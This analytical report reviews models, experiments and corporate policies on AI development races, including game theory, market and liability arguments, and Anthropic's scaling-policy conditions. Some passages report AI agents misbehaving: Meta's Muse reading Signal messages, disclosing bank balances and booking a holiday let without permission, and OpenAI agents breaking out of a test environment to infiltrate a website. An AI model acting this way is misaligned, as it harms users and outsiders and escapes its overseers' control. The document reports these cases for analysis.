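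Firms can pace even if one starts ahead. A leader at the safety threshold can advance at the same speed as the threshold while the follower develops at full speed, and once the follower catches up, they pace together. The leader gives up its lead in return for a safe future. In the middle range, the firms can sustain this arrangement by threatening to race forever if either breaks away.

A model already above the safety threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up, so firms that pause there still face risk while their capabilities stand still. If the wait is short, the safe period afterwards makes up for this, but if it is too long, the firms do better to race.

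In the example, with a hazard of 5 percent a year and a discount rate of 8 percent, tied firms pause if safety would take less than about six years to catch up, and race if it would take longer. The same firms, with unchanged interests and fear of disaster, would therefore cooperate early in a race and refuse later. A leader at the threshold makes a similar calculation about its rival. It will also wait about six years for the rival to catch up, but if its lead is too large for the rival to close in that time, it races to keep the lead.

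Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that developers deploy each new model after a fixed delay, and that rivals can't see it until then. During that delay, a firm can race in secret while its rival continues to pace. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the first firm has a lead the rival can't close, because both are now moving at maximum speed.

Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the danger is greater. In the example, if the hazard is 3 percent a year, pacing breaks down once the delay exceeds about 14 months. At 5 percent, firms can tolerate a delay of just over six years, and at 10 percent or more, they can tolerate a delay of any length. Secrecy is therefore most damaging when firms think the danger is barely worth slowing down for. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the delay by reporting on models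 that a company has not yet released.

All this requires both firms to know where the safety threshold is. In practice they would probably disagree about it. A firm that believed its models were still below the threshold would speed up, thinking this was allowed, and its rival would think the firm had broken the agreement. The model also can't predict which outcome the firms will reach in the middle range, where self-interest supports both racing and pacing.

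### Paying the laggard to stay out

A leader could also offer its rival something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines a bargain between two states in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares its older discoveries.

In each period of the model, a state decides whether to do research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, one more discovery will produce transformative AI, which brings its owner a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the rival.

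Under the bargain, the leader passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The laggard gets technology the leader has already tested, without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, both start racing again.

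Paying the laggard to slow down wouldn't work as well as sharing technology with it. A laggard that received one large payment could keep the money and go on racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard was no longer a threat, and the laggard would expect this from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the agreement.

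The bargain can fail when the gap is too small, because the laggard has a good chance of winning and won't give it up. It can also fail when the gap is too large, because the leader has little to fear from a race and won't share. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the harm from losing the race is four times the benefit of winning it, and the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race when it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to race when the gap is three or more.

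This narrow window appears only when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out without being paid. If they are very valuable, both states want to keep doing research and no bargain is possible.

Stafford and Trager base the idea on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons have done so, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also explains some of this restraint.

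The comparison with nuclear technology is weakest on the most important point, which is whether civilian uses can be separated from dangerous ones. Inspectors can usually distinguish a power station from a bomb, yet critics still worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. With AI, the methods for building a good commercial system may also be the methods for building its more powerful successor. The laggard must also accept that its rival will get transformative AI. It might accept this if it expected to lose anyway, but if it expected the winner to dominate it, it might prefer sabotage, which the model doesn't include.

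### Where the models disagree

The models give different answers about three changes that people often hope would slow a race.

| Model | A worse disaster | A bigger lead | More visible progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Favours pausing | Leader pauses more readily, laggard less | Not included |
| Tan | No effect on who deploys | Not included | Helps early, may cause a final sprint |
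| Gan | Favours slowing down | Not included | Sharing all discoveries ends the race |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Favours pacing | Leader is less willing to wait | Favours pacing |
| Stafford and Trager | Costlier accidents favour a bargain | Helps up to a point | Helpful but not essential |

The disagreement about disasters is about whether a party can reduce the danger by holding back. If it can, the prospect of a worse disaster gives it more reason to do so. Tan assumes it can't. That assumption seems too pessimistic for the present, when several companies are training dangerous models and each adds to the total risk. It might become accurate in the last weeks before a deployment that a rival had already decided on. Warnings about AI are therefore more likely to slow a race if they come before either side thinks the other is committed.

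A long lead doesn't make mutual restraint easy in any of the three models that include one. It can leave the laggard with nothing to lose by taking risks, and the leader with little reason to wait or share. A country that wants an agreement might therefore do better to seek one before its lead becomes overwhelming.

In the technology-sharing bargain that Stafford and Trager model, a bigger prize for the winner makes the leader more afraid of being overtaken, and so more willing to share technology with the laggard if it stays out of the race. Outside this bargain, a bigger prize makes racing more attractive.

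The models also treat openness differently because they consider different kinds of it. Fudenberg and Koh want firms to see each other's progress so that no firm can cheat for long. Tan agrees that monitoring calms a race while deployment is far off, but argues, without deriving this from the model, that a state that sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

Gan imagines companies that publish every capability discovery immediately. Each company's research would then advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace that was best for the group. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies release their work late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

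### What nobody has measured

The most important unknown is how bad leaders think a disaster would be compared with losing. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner facing a racing laggard pauses once it rates the harm of a disaster at about 1.4 times the value of a safe win, while the laggard pauses only at about 3.6 times. No survey or intelligence report can measure a government's rating precisely. The rating is a judgement, so it could also change after an election.

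The amount of danger that speed adds is equally unclear. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those researchers were estimating the danger of AI as a whole, while the model requires the difference in danger between racing and pausing. That difference could be much smaller if a careful project would also be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh do not specify the size of the danger.

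Researchers have no agreed way to locate the safety threshold or measure how fast it is moving. They also can't yet convert a difference in test scores into the capability gap of these models. Two companies with similar public scores may be far apart if one has a much better unreleased model.

Some of the other quantities should be easier to estimate. Sales data could show how many customers a company loses when a rival releases a better model first, which would at least test the commercial part of Gan's contest. Companies already know how long they hold models before release, so an evaluator with access could report the delay that Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on.

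## Can competition make developers safer?

In most models where racing endangers everyone, safety slows a developer down. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, thinks safety is becoming a way to win. On 15 September 2026, a few days after Amodei called for slower development, Zuckerberg argued in a post on X that AI companies can each choose a safe pace without an agreement, because customers and courts already punish carelessness.

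### Zuckerberg's case

The post was largely about agents, AI programs that do things for their users, such as sending messages or booking hotels. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, quotes Zuckerberg as writing that people won't want agents that are misaligned with them and don't do what they ask, which gives companies "a strong natural incentive" to improve. He expects alignment to become one of the main differences between competing models, so a company that neglects it will fall behind. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, added that such a company's customers would "move to more aligned options", according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. Zuckerberg also wrote that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated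 approach* (2026) reports.

If an AI product must be aligned to sell, just as a lock must keep strangers out, then a lagging developer that skimps on safety will fall further behind. *Racing to the precipice* assumes the opposite trade-off, in which every precaution lowers a team's score. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, argued at a conference that the choice between speed and safe products is a false one.

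Zuckerberg's main evidence is Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September after holding it back for several months to make it safer and more secure. ABC News reports that he stressed Meta hadn't first asked other companies to do the same. This counts against the claim that companies are locked into racing, because Meta waited without any promise that its competitors would. But only Meta knows how much of the delay was spent on safety and how much on finishing the product, and holding back a product is different from slowing the training of the next model.

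Zuckerberg has been less tolerant of other companies' delays. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* describes an interview in which he said that some labs train more advanced models and then don't release them. He presumably distinguishes between delaying a release to finish a product and keeping a powerful model for oneself, but outsiders would often struggle to tell which a company was doing.

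Zuckerberg also said that Meta is not racing towards recursive self-improvement. It has committed "the significant majority" of its computing power to serving people, and he suggested that other companies do the same. Wang called a race to recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models, according to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*.

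This could be a real restraint. In Gan's model, racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, so a company that put in well below half would progress more slowly. But Zuckerberg gave no percentage, and even a small share of Meta's computing power is a lot. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, counts Meta among five companies that together own two thirds of the world's computing power. Customers also can't see how Meta divides its computers between products and research, so market pressure does little to enforce this commitment.

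### A market that pays for safety

Tsoy (2026) makes the argument precise in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot saves each agency money, but it sometimes causes an accident, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation or gets it fined.

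The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before competing for customers. More training data makes accidents rarer, though each extra batch helps less than the one before.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. The agency gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Competing agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

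The table applies Tsoy's formulas to agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). In this example, doubling an agency's safety data halves its remaining accident costs, and the provider does too little safety work to replace the agencies' own. The figures show the amount of safety data behind each agency's chatbot, scaled so that an agency with no competitors has 100.

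| Competing agencies | Level the agencies choose | Level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 92 | 71 |
| 5 | 74 | 38 |

Five agencies choose nearly twice the level of safety that would maximise industry profit, which supports Zuckerberg's view. But they choose about a quarter less than a monopolist would, because each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. In these formulas, competition makes firms safer than they would be if they colluded over safety spending, but never safer than a monopolist, however similar their products are.

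A large number of agencies can change this by giving the provider more reason to invest in safety. The provider's safety work improves every agency's chatbot at once, so the benefit grows with the number of agencies. The provider may then do so much that the agencies stop adding any safety work of their own.

The provider may still invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. If it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gains through bargaining, and needs four times as much data to double the effect, it will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each negotiates separately. As long as they still do their own safety work, they make up the shortfall, but each wastes effort repeating what the provider could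 have done once. If the provider does all the safety work, any shortfall reaches the customers.

Frontier developers are the providers in this example, but the competition that raises safety is between the travel agencies. Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers and concludes that competition between them would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged. The argument is rough and depends on customers finding it costly to switch. If it is right, rivalry between Meta and Anthropic wouldn't make either company safer.

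The model also leaves out the pressures that make a race dangerous. In the model, developers get no reward for being first, and extra safety training never makes a chatbot slower or less useful. Tsoy considers only lesser errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks.

### Harms that customers don't notice

After Muse's launch, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse doing things they hadn't wanted it to do. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, which carries the story, describes a man who was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it gave him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many were hallucinations, or invented details, which it had already fixed. Reuters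 couldn't establish whether the balances belonged to real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*.

Zuckerberg's argument applies best to these faults. A user can delete the app if they receive a stranger's bank balance or if, as one employee reported, Muse books a non-refundable holiday let without permission. Meta therefore has a strong reason to fix such faults, even though several months of extra work didn't remove them all.

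Another employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service she hadn't knowingly connected to Muse. The employee could change her settings, but her sister had never chosen to use Muse and had no settings to change. Because the sister wasn't a Muse customer, Meta wouldn't lose one if she objected.

An agent that is perfectly aligned with its user can leave outsiders even worse off. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network will prefer an agent that obeys them. The Next Web reports that Zuckerberg's answer is to give everyone an AI that can strengthen their own defences. This might work if defence is cheap and the hospital acts in time. Platformer objects that he treats AI safety as a question of how to distribute power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. Spreading power widely helps protect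 people from someone who misuses an obedient AI, but it helps much less if the AI obeys nobody.

Some harms also occur before a product has customers. In July OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated a website, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. No user could have prevented this by choosing a different product. Customers might punish a company afterwards, but only if they find out, so a company that expects to lose business has a reason to keep quiet.

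### What liability adds

The law can protect people whom the market ignores, because a victim can sue a company without having been its customer. In August, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims, unrelated to AI, that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. If the claims were right, the design that harmed children also kept people using the products, so competition for users rewarded it. The settlement came long after Meta had built the products, and such a delay is a serious weakness if AI causes harm quickly.

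Which company has to pay for accidents may matter less than one would expect. In Tsoy's model, moving part of the existing liability from the travel agencies to the provider leaves safety unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees. New liability gives all the companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable, which reduces what they will spend on prevention. It improves safety overall if extra training can prevent most accidents, but may reduce safety if many would happen regardless of training.

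A bigger difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion could cause an accident costing $5 trillion, and that a precaution would lower the chance of this from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth $25 billion to society. But the company's shareholders can lose only $500 billion, so the precaution is worth $2.5 billion to them, and they would refuse to pay $3 billion for it even if the accident were ten times as bad.

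Compulsory insurance would help up to the amount insurers could cover. Courts could also impose heavy damages for small accidents that revealed the kind of carelessness that could cause a large one, while the company could still pay. Neither would work if the first accident killed everyone, since nobody would be left to sue. Liability therefore works best against harms large enough to be worth a lawsuit but small enough for the company to survive.

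### Do safer practices spread?

Competition could also improve safety if companies copied one another's precautions. The clearest example is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind the next May. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, promised governments that they would publish their own, so competition alone doesn't explain the spread of these frameworks.

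Amodei thinks responsible practices spread between AI companies largely through recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic hires join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He adds that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

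The mechanism is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety. But Amodei is describing the success of his own strategy, he doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and a company can become interested in something without adopting it. Candidates also have to judge a company mostly by what it publishes, so competing for them rewards good documents more reliably than good practice, at least until they join and see for themselves.

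Embedded evaluators offer a better test of whether competition can make developers safer. In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI would adopt a similar approach (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. A race to the top should start this way, with one company acting alone and its closest competitor promising to match it.

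However, developers can copy a promise of access much more easily than they can match the access itself. Zuckerberg, too, calls independent evaluators "industry best practice" and says Meta already uses them in several areas. That could mean anything from a week's testing of a finished model to a permanent desk inside the company. He also wants a more diverse group of evaluators, which TechCentral.ie interprets as a dig at Anthropic, a company critics accuse of favouring evaluators with close links to it.

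To tell whether OpenAI had copied Anthropic's practice or only its wording, one would have to compare who chooses each company's evaluators, whether they can read internal messages, and whether they can publish their findings without permission. The best evidence would be that a company changed or held back a model because of its evaluators. Even without such evidence, similar documents have some value because employees and journalists can hold the company to what it wrote.

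### The charge of a race to the bottom

Copying can also make things worse. Writing in The Argument in November 2026, Kobe Yank-Jacobs accepts that AI is a race and that Anthropic is trying to make it a race to the top. He argues that this fails if a major rival gains ground by putting speed and scale ahead of safeguards, because the careful companies then risk falling behind. He thinks Meta is now strong enough to do this. Meta's Muse is popular, and in October the company released Muse Wonder, which reviewers rated among the most capable models.

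Much of Yank-Jacobs's article is about Zuckerberg himself, whom he accuses of changing his principles whenever it suited Facebook. Even if that is true, Zuckerberg could still be right about markets. Facebook's history matters more as evidence about customers. By Yank-Jacobs's account, the company made teenagers addicted and amplified political extremism, yet it grew into one of the world's largest businesses.

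Other critics of Meta's position support competition. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg is right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everybody used Meta's systems. His group wants as much competition as possible.

Zuckerberg's September post already contains a reply to Yank-Jacobs: a company can't gain ground for long by neglecting alignment because its users will leave. Both men expect companies to imitate whatever succeeds, but they disagree about what customers will tolerate. Muse may provide some evidence. It passed 10 million downloads before most users could have read about the stray bank balances and the Signal messages. If those users stay, other companies may conclude that they can release a similar agent just as early. But the users may also stay because Meta has fixed the faults,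 as Zuckerberg would predict.

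## What do experiments and simulated races show?

Yank-Jacobs fears that careful companies will follow a careless rival that gains ground. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated this situation on a small scale by paying pairs of strangers to play rival companies online.

### Two companies and a prize

In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Tied players got 50 each.

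Players also earned points each round. If both chose safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Besides being faster, an unsafe choice therefore earned more points that round, whatever the rival did.

At the end, the winner could suffer a setback that cancelled everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. At 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A player who finished behind faced no such risk.

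The table gives the expected points, calculated from the paper's formulas, for players who make the same choice in every round. The last column shows how often people actually chose unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | People's unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 55.8% |
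| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56.4% |

At the lowest risk level, two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At the two higher levels, this simplified version is an assurance game. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, two safe players earn more than eight times as much as two unsafe ones. People still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

One reason is that real players could change their choices between rounds. In a nine-round race, a player who chose unsafe just once against a rival who was always safe would finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. Even at the highest risk level, the chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, and the player could expect about 99 points instead of 59. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that constant safety is never an equilibrium once players can use plans like this.

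### What changed people's choices

The experiment confirmed neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't. They added the group with a 10 percent maximum risk after seeing the first results. Those players chose the unsafe option about eight percentage points more often than the others.

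An exploratory analysis of 338 players, 44 percent of whom were South African, found that the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, after allowing for the level of risk, the player's own last move and who was ahead. This fits Yank-Jacobs's fear. It also suggests that restraint can spread if rivals can see it, though the analysis doesn't prove that one player's move caused the other's.

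The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. For players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction. The effect is hard to isolate partly because players get ahead by choosing unsafe, so the leaders in any round include many people who were reckless from the start.

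Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should concentrate on reducing competitive pressure. That may be right, but every participant faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would behave with less of it. A comparison group playing for the same money without a rival would have helped test this.

The experiment also tests a different danger from the shared hazard that worries most people about advanced AI. In a setback, the unsafe winner loses everything and the rival loses nothing, so a player can escape the danger by losing the race. That would not work in a disaster that harmed everyone. At the 90 percent level, a player who chose safe once and then matched an unsafe rival would finish half a step behind and expect about 17 points, compared with 7 for a player who stayed even with the rival throughout.

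People might be more or less careful with a shared hazard. Each player would bear only part of the harm they caused, which weakens the selfish reason for caution, but many people are reluctant to ruin a stranger. We therefore can't infer much from the 56 percent figure about how often people would gamble with a shared disaster, let alone how often a company's board would.

### Language models in the same race

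Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and several much smaller ones. Each model played against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent. Three of Google's Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came closest to the human average of 56 percent.

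Groups with similar averages can behave very differently. A clustering algorithm sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's play fell into three, all of them mostly safe. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, while people barely distinguished between the two. Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano did.

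The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of unsafe choices by about 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. The results of races simulated with language models may therefore depend more on how researchers word the prompts than on how companies behave.

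Language models may also fail to keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. This was not one of the seven models, and Claude Opus 5 may well do much better, but a model can produce a plausible series of moves without correctly tracking who is winning.

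The study then added more companies, using only the two small OpenAI models.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 22% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as companies were added, although in most of the theoretical models extra competitors make a race more dangerous. GPT-5.4-nano was much less safe here than in the two-company game, but the study didn't run a matched comparison with two companies. Adding a company also changed the payments in each round and lengthened the prompt, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the number of companies.

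GPT-5-nano did behave as the falling-behind theory predicts when its prompt didn't describe the executive. It chose the unsafe option 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. With the most risk-loving descriptions, the order reversed, and leaders chose it 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect the order reversed because unsafe play had put those leaders ahead, a problem that also affects the human results.

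### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they simulate a richer situation. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two policies and assigns its AI researchers to projects, openly or in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

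The teams playing companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that AI safety was important, while often neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team that was about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to delay because of imminent safety concerns. No team did, although outside the game many players knew and cared about the risks. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had the most advanced systems, and the facilitators report that this often prevented a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same firms can also cooperate early in a race and refuse later.

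Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources chose to cheat. The rules made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification, so the games aren't evidence that verification works.

Teams also stole research secrets or models in most games, sometimes wiping out a lead that had taken years to build. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched a cyberattack or military strike to stop the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. They came to think that a good outcome depends on each side promising to respect the other's autonomy, whoever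 gets the technology first.

Players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and as more predictable, partly because American elections kept disrupting agreements. They portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end of the game. The Chinese government and its technology company usually acted together, while American companies often acted without their government's knowledge.

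This may reveal more about the players than about China, since most of them came from Europe or the United States and were more comfortable playing Western characters. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that a confident performance is necessarily accurate, and observe that even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. Still, players mostly did not portray China as the reckless party, even though they were free to do so.

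The paper lists other weaknesses. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they admit they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Groups heard about the exercise by word of mouth, so many participants already belonged to circles concerned about AI risk.

The designers also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened, so a race in the game is weak evidence that one would happen in reality. The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative because the rules left that choice open, but the game rewarded winning, and players faced no real consequences for gambling with humanity's future.

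### Does it help to talk?

None of these studies shows whether denying that one is racing changes what a rival does. Neither the players in the human experiment, who were anonymous, nor the language models could send each other messages. The teams in Intelligence Rising talked constantly, but there were no games without talking for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency, commitment and monitoring among the things future experiments should test. No AI race experiment appears to have varied what rivals say about their intentions or whether they can inspect each other, although one may exist.

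Results from simpler games are somewhat encouraging. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, treats it as well established that communication substantially raises cooperation between people. Its own experiment tests whether this also works with an AI partner, by letting people chat before every round, only before the first, or never. If talking helps people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, they trust non-binding talk more than the simplest theory implies they should.

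However, a chief executive's denial is a weaker form of communication than laboratory players have. They can promise each other a particular move, see within minutes whether the promise was kept, and retaliate in the next round if it wasn't. A chief executive who says AI is not a race commits to no particular move, and a rival may need months to discover what the company was really doing.

People's beliefs about a rival can also affect how hard they compete. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) reports an auction experiment with 1,395 British participants, who held back against a competitor labelled an optimising machine. But the researchers supplied those labels, whereas a denial comes from a rival that wants to be believed. Yoder and Haynes's experiments support Kydd's theory of reassurance, but they concern costly signals, so they don't show that a bare statement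 would reassure a rival.

If a denial had any effect in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, it would probably be strongest in the first round, because after that each player can see what the other has done. That round could still matter a great deal, because players who then copy each other will stay safe for the whole race if both start safe, stay unsafe if both start unsafe, and take turns being unsafe if only one does. AI companies see each other's conduct late and incompletely, so a denial could influence or mislead them for longer.

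A direct test would need only small changes to the game. Half of the pairs could exchange a message about their plans before the first round, and some of those could also lose money if they didn't do what they said. Another group could play without seeing the rival's moves unless both agreed to inspection. If the free messages worked as well as those backed by a penalty, that would be evidence against the sceptical view of denials, at least among strangers playing for £2.

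## How have AI companies behaved under competitive pressure?

AI companies can observe less of what their rivals do than the players in these experiments could, but there is a public record of their model rankings, safety policies and announced pauses.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from more than 50 tests into an index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for 100 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led the index between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each.

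The leading model changes more often than the leading company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini in the lead in December 2024, so the company led for at least 194 days in a row. By the scores in Epoch's table, it also led from December 2025 to June 2026 with a series of models. But its margin was sometimes tiny, so even a half-year lead may not have given it time for extra testing. In June its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

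The index also leaves out models without public scores. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model in the first half of 2026, so the real order may have been different.

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, and always by at least four. A six-week delay would use up about a fifth of that average lead, but it would take up most of the time a typical model stays at the top. An American company that says it can't delay by six weeks is therefore more likely to be worried about its American rivals than its Chinese ones.

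The leading American companies know they are nearly level, so *Racing to the precipice* suggests they would show very little caution.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's main safety policy used to promise restraint whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that pledge with a new set of plans and promises, some of which depend on competitors. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains these conditions:

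| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
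| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The appendix doesn't specify how many months ahead Anthropic must be for its lead to be significant. If a lead of a few weeks wouldn't count, a company in a contest this close might never have to delay.

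The first two promises also apply only to highly capable models. Anthropic would consider a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seemed to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that the second condition requires progress as a whole to speed up. If AI did much of the research but other sources of progress slowed enough to cancel out the gain, that would not count.

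None of the promises requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the case that most worries people who model races. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But rivals can't predict from that freedom whether Anthropic will pause.

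The promises resemble a sensible strategy in an assurance game, but the second requires strong evidence about every competitor near the threshold. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only 41 percent.

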